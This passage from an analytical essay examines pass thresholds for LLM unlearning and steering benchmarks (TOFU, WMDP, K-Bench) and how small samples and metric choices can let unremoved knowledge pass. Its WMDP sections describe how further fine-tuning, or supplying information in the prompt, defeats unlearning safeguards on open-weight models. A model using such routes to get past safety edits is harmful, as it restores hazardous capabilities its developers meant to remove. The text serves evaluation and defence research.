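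If 42% of the unlearned model's ratios are below 0.8 and 30% of the retain model's are, the gap at that point is 0.12. D is the largest such gap at any point, and the p-value is the probability of a D at least that large if both lists came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this p-value "forget quality", so a higher number counts as better forgetting.

"TOFU: A Task of Fictitious Unlearning for LLMs" gives reasons for most of its test's design. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rather than a t-test because a t-test compares only averages. It avoids raw probabilities because two retain models trained with different random seeds can give the same answer different probabilities. For the cutoff, it refers only to "the common significance threshold of 0.05".

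### How 0.05 became a pass mark

In the original paper, Maini and colleagues used the 0.05 cutoff mainly to show that unlearning had failed. They tried four simple methods: gradient ascent, GradDiff, a version that keeps the model's predictions on retained data close to the original ones, and one that trains the model to reply "I don't know". None reached 0.05 on the smallest forget set. The p-values for Phi were all below 0.001, and those for Llama never rose above 0.01. Doubling the training time for Phi didn't help. On the larger sets some models scored well, but by then their general ability had collapsed. A p-value below 0.05 is reasonable evidence that two models differ, so the cutoff was suited to showing failure.

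Later papers used the 0.05 cutoff in the other direction. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) describes a p-value above 0.05 as indicating successful unlearning. Its method, AltPO, trains the model to prefer invented but plausible answers to the ones it should forget. Forget quality on the largest set was 0.74 with five invented answers per question and fell to 0.25 with ten. The paper notes that 0.25 is still above the threshold, "demonstrating effective forgetting". With a single invented answer the score was 0.06, which would also pass.

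Unusually, Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025) defend the 0.05 cutoff in *DP2Unlearning*. They call it a widely accepted standard but concede that its justification depends on the context. They argue that with a dataset of 4,000 instances, 0.05 avoids too much sensitivity to minor shifts and still detects meaningful differences. But the test uses only the forget set, which has at most 400 questions. A larger dataset would also make the same cutoff more sensitive to minor shifts, and with 4,000 questions the test would fail a model for a gap of just over 0.03.

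The TOFU paper also says that researchers sometimes prefer a smaller cutoff, such as 0.01, where errors are costly. That makes sense when researchers hope for a low p-value, but in TOFU they hope for a high one, so lowering the cutoff to 0.01 makes the test easier to pass.

### Why fewer questions make passing easier

A high p-value means only that the test did not detect a difference between the two models. With few questions, the test can miss a large difference. Al Mahmud and colleagues wrongly define the p-value as the probability that the two models behave alike.

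The formula that Maini and colleagues give for the test shows how large. If both models answer the same n questions, the largest gap that passes at a cutoff of α is

$$D_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{\alpha}{2}} \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}}$$

For α = 0.05, the first factor is 1.36. The last column below gives the approximate p-value for a gap of 0.12 in every case.

| Authors to forget | Questions | Largest gap that passes | p-value for a gap of 0.12 |
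|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.30 | over 0.9 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.006 |

The same gap passes comfortably with 40 questions, passes with 200 and fails clearly with 400, so someone who wanted a pass could get one by asking fewer questions. A small sample works against a drug company, which usually wants its trial to show an effect, but it helps a developer who wants to show no difference. An equivalence test, of the kind that regulators use for generic medicines, removes the incentive to ask fewer questions by requiring proof that the difference is small.

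With a 0.05 cutoff, the test would wrongly fail an unlearned model that behaves like the retain model about 5% of the time, however many questions there were. The cutoff does not limit how often a model that still holds the data will pass.

As a check, Maini and colleagues compared the retain models with the original Llama model, which had never been trained on any of the invented authors. The p-value was 0.165 with 40 questions, 0.030 with 200 and 0.003 with 400. Working back through the formula gives gaps of about 0.25, 0.15 and 0.13. At the 0.05 cutoff, the original model passes only the 40-question test, where its measured gap was widest. Small samples produce wider gaps by chance, so the true difference may have been similar each time. The model fails the other two tests despite having nothing to forget, presumably because it never learned the style of the benchmark's answers. Maini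 and colleagues nevertheless count all three comparisons as cases in which the test can't tell the models apart.

The original four methods failed even on the smallest set, where the lenient test allowed a gap of 0.30. That leniency may have helped in a later rerun, in which Mekala and colleagues tuned each method's settings more thoroughly on a Llama 2 model and averaged forget quality over three random seeds. NPO, in this table, is a gentler form of gradient ascent.

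| Method | 40 questions | 200 questions | 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.24 | 0.004 | 0.0000002 |
| GradDiff | 0.10 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| NPO | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| AltPO | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

Gradient ascent and GradDiff pass only on the smallest forget set. Forgetting two authors may also be easier than forgetting twenty, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the number of questions. But it does show that "passed at 0.05" means little without the size of the forget set.

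A broken model can also pass the test. Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing gibberish may assign similarly low probabilities to right and wrong answers, and so resemble the retain model. They rely on the separate utility score to catch such models, but that score leaves out the forgotten authors. Mekala and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge whether the answers about those authors were sensible and consistent with the question. The GradDiff model that passed with 40 questions scored 0.05 out of 1. NPO, which passed with a p-value of 0.68 on the largest set, scored 0.20 there. Mekala and colleagues also ran the same statistical test on how gibberish-like the answers were. NPO's p-value was less than one in a trillion, so it clearly differed from the retain model on that measure.

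### Other choices that move the score

Forget quality also depends on which wording of the correct answer the tester uses. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) applied gradient ascent to a Llama 3.1 model that had learned the TOFU authors. They report forget quality as a logarithm, so zero is perfect and lower is worse. On the smallest set, it rose from −20.73 before unlearning to −5.03 afterwards, although the model still recited answers word for word, including that one author's father was a florist and mother a game developer. When they tested with the original answers instead of reworded ones, the score dropped to −31.05.

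The logarithms are reported as base 10, although 40 questions can't produce a p-value as low as the last figure would then imply. Even −5.03 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05 in any usual base, so this model never falsely passed. The danger is treating a better score as evidence of partial forgetting.

Cho and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't rely on fixed answers. The model being tested and the retain model each generate 100 answers to every question, and the tester measures how much less probability each model assigns to the other's answers than to its own. By this measure, many unlearning methods left the model further from the retain model than it had been before unlearning. Cho and colleagues also plot how much models differ because of randomness in training alone. That difference would be a better starting point for a cutoff than 0.05 because it is unrelated to the deleted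 data, though the test would still require a retain model.

Randomness in training affects the existing test too. Researchers often train one model, unlearn from it several times with different random seeds, and average the results. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, explain why this isn't enough. If a researcher trains I models and runs unlearning J times on each, the variance of the average score is

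$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

The two σ² terms are the variance due to training and to unlearning. Repeating the unlearning on a single trained model shrinks only the second. Lanyon and colleagues trained five small Llama models on TOFU that differed only in their seeds, then removed the two-author forget set from each. For some methods, including gradient ascent, individual results covered nearly the full range of possible outcomes, so the same method could pass on one model and fail on another. Five models are too few to estimate how often this happens, but each takes only about ten minutes to train, so testing more would be quick.

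This is a bigger problem for a paper that recommends a method than for a company that checks one finished model, because the company only needs to know whether its own model passed. But the company can't rely on a published pass for the same method.

### Cutoffs from models with a known history

A more careful way to find a cutoff is to score models known to have the information and models known to lack it, and see what score separates the two groups. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) did this for 12 measures of remaining knowledge. It is a shared software framework for running unlearning methods and benchmarks, and three of TOFU's five authors also worked on it.

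Dorna and colleagues trained 60 versions of a small Llama model. Thirty learned the facts about the 20 authors in the largest forget set, from the original questions, reworded answers or biographies. The other thirty learned only about the remaining authors, though some also trained on material of a similar form, such as wrong answers or biographies of real celebrities. Within each group, the models also differed in how fast and how long they trained. For each measure, the team chose the cutoff that sorted the most models correctly.

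A measure's faithfulness here is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen model with the knowledge higher than a randomly chosen model without it. A faithfulness of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the measure separates the two groups perfectly.

These cutoffs are much better justified than a borrowed 0.05, since anyone can see how many known cases they get right. But choosing the cutoff that gets the most cases right is still a value judgement, because it treats a false pass and a false alarm as equally bad. A person whose medical history is in the model would probably object more to a false pass. None of the 60 models had gone through unlearning, so the cutoffs may work less well on models that have been trained to withhold an answer. Dorna and colleagues used the cutoffs to select models for their next experiment, not to approve any for release.

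That experiment tested whether a measure still gives the same result after the model is changed. It applied two kinds of change to about 400 models produced by eight unlearning methods. Quantisation stores the weights less precisely to save memory, and should not bring back knowledge that is really gone. Relearning is a short round of training on the forgotten questions. If an unlearned model picks up the facts faster than a retain model does, the measure probably missed knowledge that was still there. In the table, higher is better in every column, and the overall score combines the other columns using harmonic means.

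| Measure | Faithfulness | Robust to quantisation | Robust to relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap with the right answer (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership test based on loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

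Extraction strength measures how little of an answer a tester must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. Exact memorisation is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly. A membership test estimates from the model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data.

The truth ratio separates the two groups best of all 12 measures, which supports Maini and colleagues' choice of it. It does poorly on relearning, so a good truth ratio after unlearning is weak evidence that the facts are hard to recover. Dorna and colleagues tested a version that scores one model at a time, so their results are not evidence for or against the p-value that TOFU computes from the truth ratio, or the 0.05 cutoff.

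### The 20% filter

Before testing robustness, Dorna and colleagues excluded every model that had lost more than 20% of its utility. They argue that such models are unusable in practice, so nobody would need to know whether their unlearning is robust. This argument supports having a limit but doesn't explain why it should be 20%.

The filter also makes the measures look somewhat better. Dorna and colleagues report that without it, the measures became even less robust to quantisation. They kept it "to better align with common unlearning reporting practices", so the figure rests on convention.

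They did not apply the same limit when they compared the unlearning methods. RMU came second in their main ranking with a utility score of 0.61, where 1 is the level before unlearning. That score also counts fluency, so it differs slightly from the quantity used in the filter, but a 39% loss would be hard to reconcile with the view that a model is unusable after losing 20%.

### One set of results, two winners

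The main ranking uses the harmonic mean of three scores. The memorisation score is higher when less of the forgotten material remains, and the privacy score is higher when the model's response to membership tests is closer to the retain model's. The utility score measures the model's remaining general ability. Dorna and colleagues left privacy out of a second ranking.

| Model | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility | Total with privacy | Total without |
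|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

When privacy is left out of the scoring, GradDiff moves from last of eight methods to first, and SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, drops from first to sixth. GradDiff also beats the retain model by a wide margin, although the retain model is supposed to be the ideal result. This happens because the memorisation score keeps rising as the model's knowledge of the facts falls. A model that has never met an author still gets some words right by guessing and by following the form of the question, so a much worse result shows that someone has tampered with the model.

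A definition of success that leaves out privacy is therefore hard to defend, but it is close to what a developer can measure. The privacy scores need a retain model, so Dorna and colleagues did not use them when tuning the methods. They gave each method 27 trials and kept the version with the best combination of memorisation and utility. GradDiff wins under that same rule, so the tuning may have pushed every method towards forgetting too much. They say finding the ideal ranking rule is beyond the scope of their work.

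Other researchers continue to design their own measures. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, test on TOFU but rank methods by two combined scores of their own.

### Certified removal

A p-value doesn't state how much difference is acceptable. Certified removal starts from that quantity. Training involves chance, so both unlearning and retraining can produce many different models. Let U be the model that comes out of unlearning and T the one that comes out of retraining without the forget set. The method must guarantee, for every set S of possible models, that

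$$P(U \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(T \in S) + \delta$$

and that the same holds with U and T exchanged. Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and delta (δ) allows a small extra amount on top. If both are zero, unlearning is indistinguishable from retraining.

Suppose that δ is zero and that 1% of retraining runs would produce a model that reveals a certain detail. With ε = 1, at most 2.7% of unlearning runs may do so. With ε = 3, the limit is 20%. With ε = 10, the formula gives a number far above 100%, so there is no limit. Unlike the 0.05 cutoff, the bound doesn't loosen when a tester asks fewer questions, because it comes from a proof about the method, but outsiders can hardly check it. Maini and colleagues considered testing the condition directly but rejected this because it would mean training many language models. A 2023 unlearning competition with a similar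 test required more than 500 copies of a much smaller model.

Al Mahmud and colleagues use differential privacy, a related guarantee that the result of a computation hardly depends on any one record. They first train a base model under this protection, either by replacing informative phrases with randomly chosen similar ones or by limiting each example's influence on the weights and adding noise. They then fine-tune a copy on the real data and deploy that copy. When someone asks for erasure, they discard the copy and fine-tune the base model again without that person's data. The protected base model is the only part of the new model that depends on the deleted records, so the guarantee carries over. Handling a request takes about half as much training as starting again. The method has to be in place before the first training run, so it can't help with models already in use.

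Someone must still choose ε and δ. Al Mahmud and colleagues cite advice from the inventors of differential privacy that ε should not exceed 1 for meaningful protection and that values above 10 are too weak. They tried five values of ε from 0.5 to 100. With the noise method, which they had the resources to run only on Phi, measured forgetting and utility were nearly the same at every value. A developer can't choose ε from experiments of this kind, because the guarantee concerns the worst case and the tests measure typical behaviour. With phrase replacement on Llama 2, low values reduced utility, so choosing ε meant trading protection against performance.

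They follow the rule that δ should be smaller than one divided by the number of records, which is 0.00025 for 4,000 questions. This treats each question as a record, but each person in TOFU has 20 questions. Under the standard rule for groups of records, a guarantee of ε = 1 for one question becomes ε = 20 for the whole person, which is no protection in practice. Whoever defines a record therefore influences the result as much as whoever picks ε.

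### What the law requires

The right to erasure in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) obliges an organisation to delete personal data "without undue delay" when one of several grounds applies, for instance when a person withdraws consent and there is no other legal basis for keeping the data. Exceptions include freedom of expression and legal claims. The regulation doesn't cover truly anonymous data. Al Mahmud and colleagues take this to mean that a model need not lose every trace of a record, as long as nobody can connect what remains to a person.

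They also write that unlearning methods without formal guarantees fail to meet the right to be forgotten. This claim goes further than the regulation, which doesn't mention mathematical guarantees. A guarantee also wouldn't be enough in itself, since one with ε = 100 permits almost anything.

In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting someone's data, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant, given the means that people are reasonably likely to use. The opinion gives no figure for "insignificant" and leaves regulators to judge each case. No data-protection regulator appears to have set a numerical pass mark for unlearning. Maini and colleagues and Al Mahmud and colleagues both cite the law as a reason to develop unlearning,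 but they take the 0.05 cutoff from statistical custom.

The 0.05 test also fits the legal right poorly, because the right belongs to each person, while the test is applied to the forget set as a whole. In the largest set, each author accounts for 20 of the 400 questions. If a method made the model match the retain model perfectly on 19 authors but removed nothing about the twentieth, the gap the test measures would be at most 0.05. The model would still pass, because the test allows a gap almost twice that size.

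## Removing hazardous knowledge: chance-level scores in the WMDP benchmark

Maini and colleagues could easily make a retain model for TOFU because they had themselves added the invented authors. But knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon comes from papers and web pages scattered through a model's original training data. Researchers who try to remove it therefore usually work without a retain model and aim for the score that random guessing would give.

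Many of them use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. A consortium of academics and technical consultants wrote its 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 concern biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. As with CounterFact, the team that chose the measure also introduced the first method to do well on it. That method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), appeared in the same paper and came second in the OpenUnlearning ranking.

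### Questions that stand in for dangerous ones

A public test can't include the most dangerous questions, so WMDP's questions cover closely related knowledge instead. Experts flagged questions they thought sensitive, and two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question. Outside lawyers helped assess whether the set complied with US export controls.

The team removed 122 biology questions in this way and kept them as a private test. The model Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that the public questions can stand in for more sensitive ones of the same kind, but it doesn't show whether a model could guide someone through a long, difficult project. Li and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions may miss hazards that appear only in longer tasks, and that relying on WMDP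 alone "may yield a false sense of model safety".

Some critics object that materials and equipment are the real obstacle to making a biological weapon. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may reduce that obstacle, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around it. But neither side estimates how much risk falls when a WMDP score drops by ten points.

### How RMU works

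RMU changes the model's activations at one layer, using two sets of text. The forget set for biology consists of research papers, including those behind the WMDP questions, and the retain set is ordinary Wikipedia text. In simplified form, RMU looks for weights that minimise

$$\lVert M_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert M_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{retain}}) - M_{\text{old}}(x_{\text{retain}}) \rVert^2$$

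M is the layer's activations on a piece of text, u is a fixed random direction, and c sets how far to push the activations in that direction. The first term drives the activations on hazardous text towards a large value that is meaningless to later layers. The second term keeps the activations on harmless text as they were. Alpha, like lambda, is the weight on preservation.

Li and colleagues also collected harmless biology and computing texts to use as retain sets. They found that RMU worked better with Wikipedia as the retain set, because text close to the forget set risked reteaching the model the knowledge RMU had removed. As a result, RMU gets few examples of the harmless biology it should protect.

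### A small average loss

Li and colleagues checked for damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU, including scores for two MMLU subjects close to the removed material.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU overall | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
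| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

RMU brought the WMDP scores to within nine points of chance and lowered MMLU scores by one or two points. Li and colleagues searched over layers and training lengths and tuned alpha, which they set at 1,200 for Zephyr, 350 for Yi and 1,600 for Mixtral. They give no rule for choosing among the results, such as a maximum loss on MMLU. A release decision would need such a rule, but ranking the methods didn't, because on Zephyr RMU had both lower WMDP scores and a higher MMLU score than the other three.

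The overall MMLU score is also a poor guide to this kind of damage. If every subject counts equally, Zephyr's loss of 26.5 points in virology lowers the average by less than half a point. Li and colleagues report the virology result and say that RMU "unlearns too much". In a separate experiment, they used RMU to remove two law subjects from Zephyr. Its score on jurisprudence, which the edit was supposed to preserve, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%, while its overall MMLU score fell only from 58.6% to 54.5%. A medical school and a bank could reasonably disagree about whether to accept the same two-point average loss.

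*The WMDP Benchmark* leaves chemistry out of its unlearning experiments because it was unclear whether the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability, but it gives no figure for either.

Later papers still use both WMDP and MMLU. *ICCU* (2026) uses MMLU to detect collateral damage. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) ranks its method above RMU because it has lower WMDP scores and a slightly higher MMLU score. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that its method lowers the cybersecurity score from 43.10% to 26.47% and MMLU from 58.90% to 58.05%. The cutoffs in these comparisons are implicit. The papers aim for a WMDP score near 25% and treat an MMLU loss of about one point as small.

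### What a score of 25% shows

The 25% target assumes that every question tests dangerous knowledge and that a model without the knowledge can only guess. Neither assumption holds. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters looked at 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged 20 of them harmless. One asks which command changes the permissions of a file. The model in that study, Gemma 2 9B, began with a score of 58%. If it kept that accuracy on the harmless questions and guessed on the rest, it would score

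$$\frac{108 \times 0.25 + 20 \times 0.58}{128} \approx 0.30$$

A model that scores 25% has therefore probably lost some harmless knowledge too. The same calculation for Zephyr, which started at 44%, gives about 28%, almost exactly its score after RMU. But the average doesn't show which questions Zephyr still answered correctly, and its 20-point loss on computer security suggests that they weren't only the harmless ones.

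In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found a different problem with the biology questions: always picking the longest option scores 46%. They dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of the 1,273. They also built a version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

O'Brien and colleagues came close to making the missing comparison model. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after filtering out documents that contained terms associated with hazardous biology. These models scored at about chance when they couldn't see the answer options together. On the multiple-choice version, they scored higher than an unfiltered model treated with circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles activations on hazardous text. The filter may have missed some documents, but the chance-level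 result suggests that the models more likely used test-taking tricks on the multiple-choice version. If so, a model that never learned the material can still score above 25%, and an edited model that scores lower may have lost the ability to read such questions.

Li and colleagues had two pieces of evidence that RMU does more than lower the score. They trained simple classifiers to read the right answer from the edited model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would extract the answer to one question from each of two fields, which succeeded on the original Yi model in under 50 steps but failed on the edited one after 2,500. Two questions are too few to support much, though, and when the team trained an edited model further on cybersecurity text, its score recovered. They write that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge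 more than unlearns it".

Other work supports that suspicion. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites a study that concluded that current methods mostly hide knowledge, much as ordinary refusal training does. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo existing protections. In their own tests, circuit breaking soon stopped working even when the further training used only harmless text, so a customer who adapts a model for office work might remove the safeguard by accident.

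Whether this matters depends on who can change the weights. Li and colleagues designed RMU for companies that keep the weights private and offer the model only through their own service. Such a company can apply the edit as the last step before deployment. Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model. The University of Oxford points out in its announcement of the *Deep Ignorance* study that nobody can recall such a model after its release.

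### How much retraining a model should withstand

Researchers have therefore begun to measure how much retraining a model withstands before the knowledge returns. This is a better test for open-weight models because it imitates what an attacker could do. It also needs two new cutoffs, one for how much retraining to try and one for the score at which the protection counts as broken.

O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as the earlier protections they tested. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering has to happen before the model exists, so it is not a surgical edit, but it gives editing methods a standard to aim for.

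The researchers based the retraining budget of 300 million tokens on the data they had, making two passes through WMDP's biology forget set. The budget was larger than those in the ten earlier papers they compared it with. This makes the test harder than the earlier ones, but a real attacker could retrain the model for longer. Each run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which a small organisation could easily afford.

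Papers from 2026 have made other choices.

| Work | Retraining applied | How it judges resistance |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 steps, about 300 million tokens | Comparison with unfiltered and circuit-broken models |
| *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* | Training on the WMDP biology texts | Stops when accuracy passes 60% or perplexity doubles |
| *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* | Three passes, or up to 60 samples | Comparison with the same method unprotected |

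*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods, only some of which were meant to survive retraining. None survived once the researchers had tried enough training settings. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) started with a model that NPO, the gentler form of gradient ascent, had brought down to 26% on the biology questions. The model's score rose to 51% after three passes of retraining, and to 63% in a test with 60 samples. With the paper's added protection, it scored 36% after 60 samples. The paper concludes that its method effectively prevents recovery, which is fair compared with NPO alone, and the model would also comfortably pass a 60% rule. But 36% is well above chance, and 60 samples is very little data compared with 300 million tokens.

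In each case the researchers who built or tested the protection decided how much testing was enough. No shared budget exists, and a number of steps alone wouldn't provide one, because the amount of data used in a step can vary widely. A better-justified budget would start from the attacker. Someone would decide which people the protection should stop, estimate their computing power, data and skill, and test up to that level. The budget might be zero for a private model that customers can't retrain, and very high for a model that a government could download.

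Li and colleagues also suggest that experts more closely test models that score above some cutoff on WMDP, but they don't say what the cutoff should be. AI companies set their own thresholds for when a dangerous capability calls for stronger safeguards.

### K-Bench and models used as agents

WMDP and TOFU test models on one question at a time. Companies increasingly deploy models as agents, which write out their reasoning, search databases and call other software before they answer. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether unlearning still works in such agents.

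The researchers invented 5,000 people, each with a date of birth, address, occupation and employer, and chose 1,000 for the forget set. In each experiment they put this information in one of three places: the model's weights, the prompt, or a store that the agent can search. They then asked the agent about the people and read six kinds of output, including its reasoning, its database results and a summary it wrote afterwards. A query counts as a leak if information that should have been forgotten appears in any of these outputs.

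In the best-known result, a Llama agent revealed secrets held in its prompt or searchable store on 22% to 86% of queries, while TOFU and a similar benchmark called MUSE detected no leak. TOFU and MUSE test what a model has memorised, and their results were accurate for the weights, which had never contained the secrets. The result shows that a clean score does not prove a whole product is safe. It is not evidence that an unlearning method failed, because the agents had not gone through any unlearning.

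The experiments with secrets in the weights are more relevant. Yu and colleagues ran 20 published methods on three models and gave each a score from 0 to 1:

$$K = (1 - \text{leakage}) \times (1 - \text{change on retained people}) \times (1 - \text{added breakdowns})$$

If a method leaks 20% of the secrets, shifts the results for retained people by 10% and makes the agent break down on 10% more queries, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.65. The formula weights leaks and breakdowns equally.

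| | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| FLAT | 0.76 | collapsed | collapsed |
| RMU | collapsed | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| LoKU | collapsed | collapsed | 0.74 |

Each of these three methods, out of 20 in total, ranks first on only one model. An agent counts as collapsed if it fails to complete its steps properly on at least half of the queries about either group of people. Agents collapsed in 32 of the 60 combinations of method and model. The cutoff is harsh on Llama, where the agent already failed on 50.5% of queries before any unlearning. LLMU raised that rate by only 2.5 points, and the agent still counted as collapsed.

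Yu and colleagues conclude that no method demonstrably removed the secrets. Low leakage can be misleading. One method, which trains the model to say "I don't know", reduced leakage on Llama to about 7%, but the agent broke down on 98% of queries, and the model still picked the secret from four options 95% of the time. Here researchers could also test a retain model, which never learned the secrets. It scored between 11% and 14% on the same four-option test, depending on the base model, rather than the 25% expected from random guessing.

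Yu and colleagues put five common methods through TOFU's statistical test on Llama, and all five failed, so none of them passed the older benchmark and then leaked. The best evidence that a test can miss leakage comes from rescoring the results for secrets stored in the weights. The verdict on a method changed in 10 of 30 cases when the researchers counted all six kinds of output instead of only the final answer. Most of the extra leakage came from the summary, so a product that never shows users a summary or the agent's intermediate steps would expose less.

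The team that built the study's benchmark chose its own limits and fixed several of them in advance, along with its statistical tests. These limits included a maximum change of 0.05 on retained people and, for partial success, at least a halving of leaks. The study is a limited guide to hazardous knowledge because it used invented personal details and models with seven to nine billion weights, and the team had to adapt many of the methods. The team says its results neither confirm nor refute what a method achieved on its original benchmark.

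### Partial removal as one safeguard among several

Li and colleagues propose unlearning as a partial defence, and suggest that a company could give ordinary users the edited model and let approved researchers use the original under strict rules. Virologists and security professionals would then still have access to the knowledge they need, which makes it easier to accept a large loss in the edited model's knowledge of those subjects.

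An edit that leaves a model's WMDP score well above chance can still be worth making if the model has other safeguards. Suppose such an edit stops half of all attempts at misuse and a filter on the model's output stops 90%. If they fail independently, 5% of attempts get past both, compared with 10% for the filter alone.

Protections against hazardous knowledge can fail together, even when they cover different gaps. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. They note that an attacker who can find that information may gain little from the model.

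These layers also work only while someone keeps them in place. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, one of the groups behind the study, describes suppression after training as plausible only where people use the model through an interface the developer monitors. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the output filter and retrain the model to undo the edit, so the 5% in the example would no longer apply.

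## Steering: how strongly to push a model's internal features

With steering, a developer can push the model's activations by any amount, so the acceptance threshold is usually a range of strengths. The push has to be strong enough to change the behaviour, but not so strong that it damages the rest of the output. After fact editing or unlearning, by contrast, a tester accepts or rejects a finished model.

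### Finding a direction and setting its strength

One common way to find a direction is to compare averages. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to flatter its users less. They run the model on some texts that contain flattery and some that don't, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{flattery}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no flattery}}$$

Sparse autoencoders, separate networks that split a model's activations into features, find directions without labelled examples. They learn to rebuild each set of activations from a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each position in the list is a feature with its own direction. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Anthropic found a feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up made the model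 talk about the bridge.

To steer, the developer adds a multiple of the direction to the activations h:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive α strengthens the behaviour, a negative one weakens it, and zero leaves the model unchanged. Some researchers instead "clamp" a feature, holding it at a fixed value whatever the text. Teams scale their directions differently, so an α of 5 in one paper may be a weaker push than 0.5 in another.

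### The "sweet spot" in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic researchers tested whether steering could reduce social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet without making the model less useful. They picked 29 of its millions of features, on subjects such as gender roles, racism and political neutrality, and tried strengths from −20 to 20, a range they call "arbitrary". They checked for damage with MMLU and with PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. To measure bias, they used BBQ, which covers nine kinds of social bias, and multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

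MMLU accuracy was highest at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that this held for all 29 features. They called the range the "sweet spot" and found a similar one on PubMedQA.

The researchers judged the edge of the acceptable range from a graph of nine steering strengths, rather than setting a maximum loss of accuracy. If the strengths were evenly spaced, they were five units apart, and the decline in accuracy could have begun anywhere between 5 and 10. The scores were also noisy, because the researchers estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question and lacked the resources for more. A rule set in advance, such as "at most one point below the unsteered model", would have given a definite edge and perhaps a narrower range.

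In *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) asked a model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" while turning up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". At strength 0, the model offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At 5, it wrote one ending with "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, its answer left out the nurse and discussed men in elementary teaching. The answer at 5 is fluent and on topic, but arguably more stereotyped than the answers at 0.

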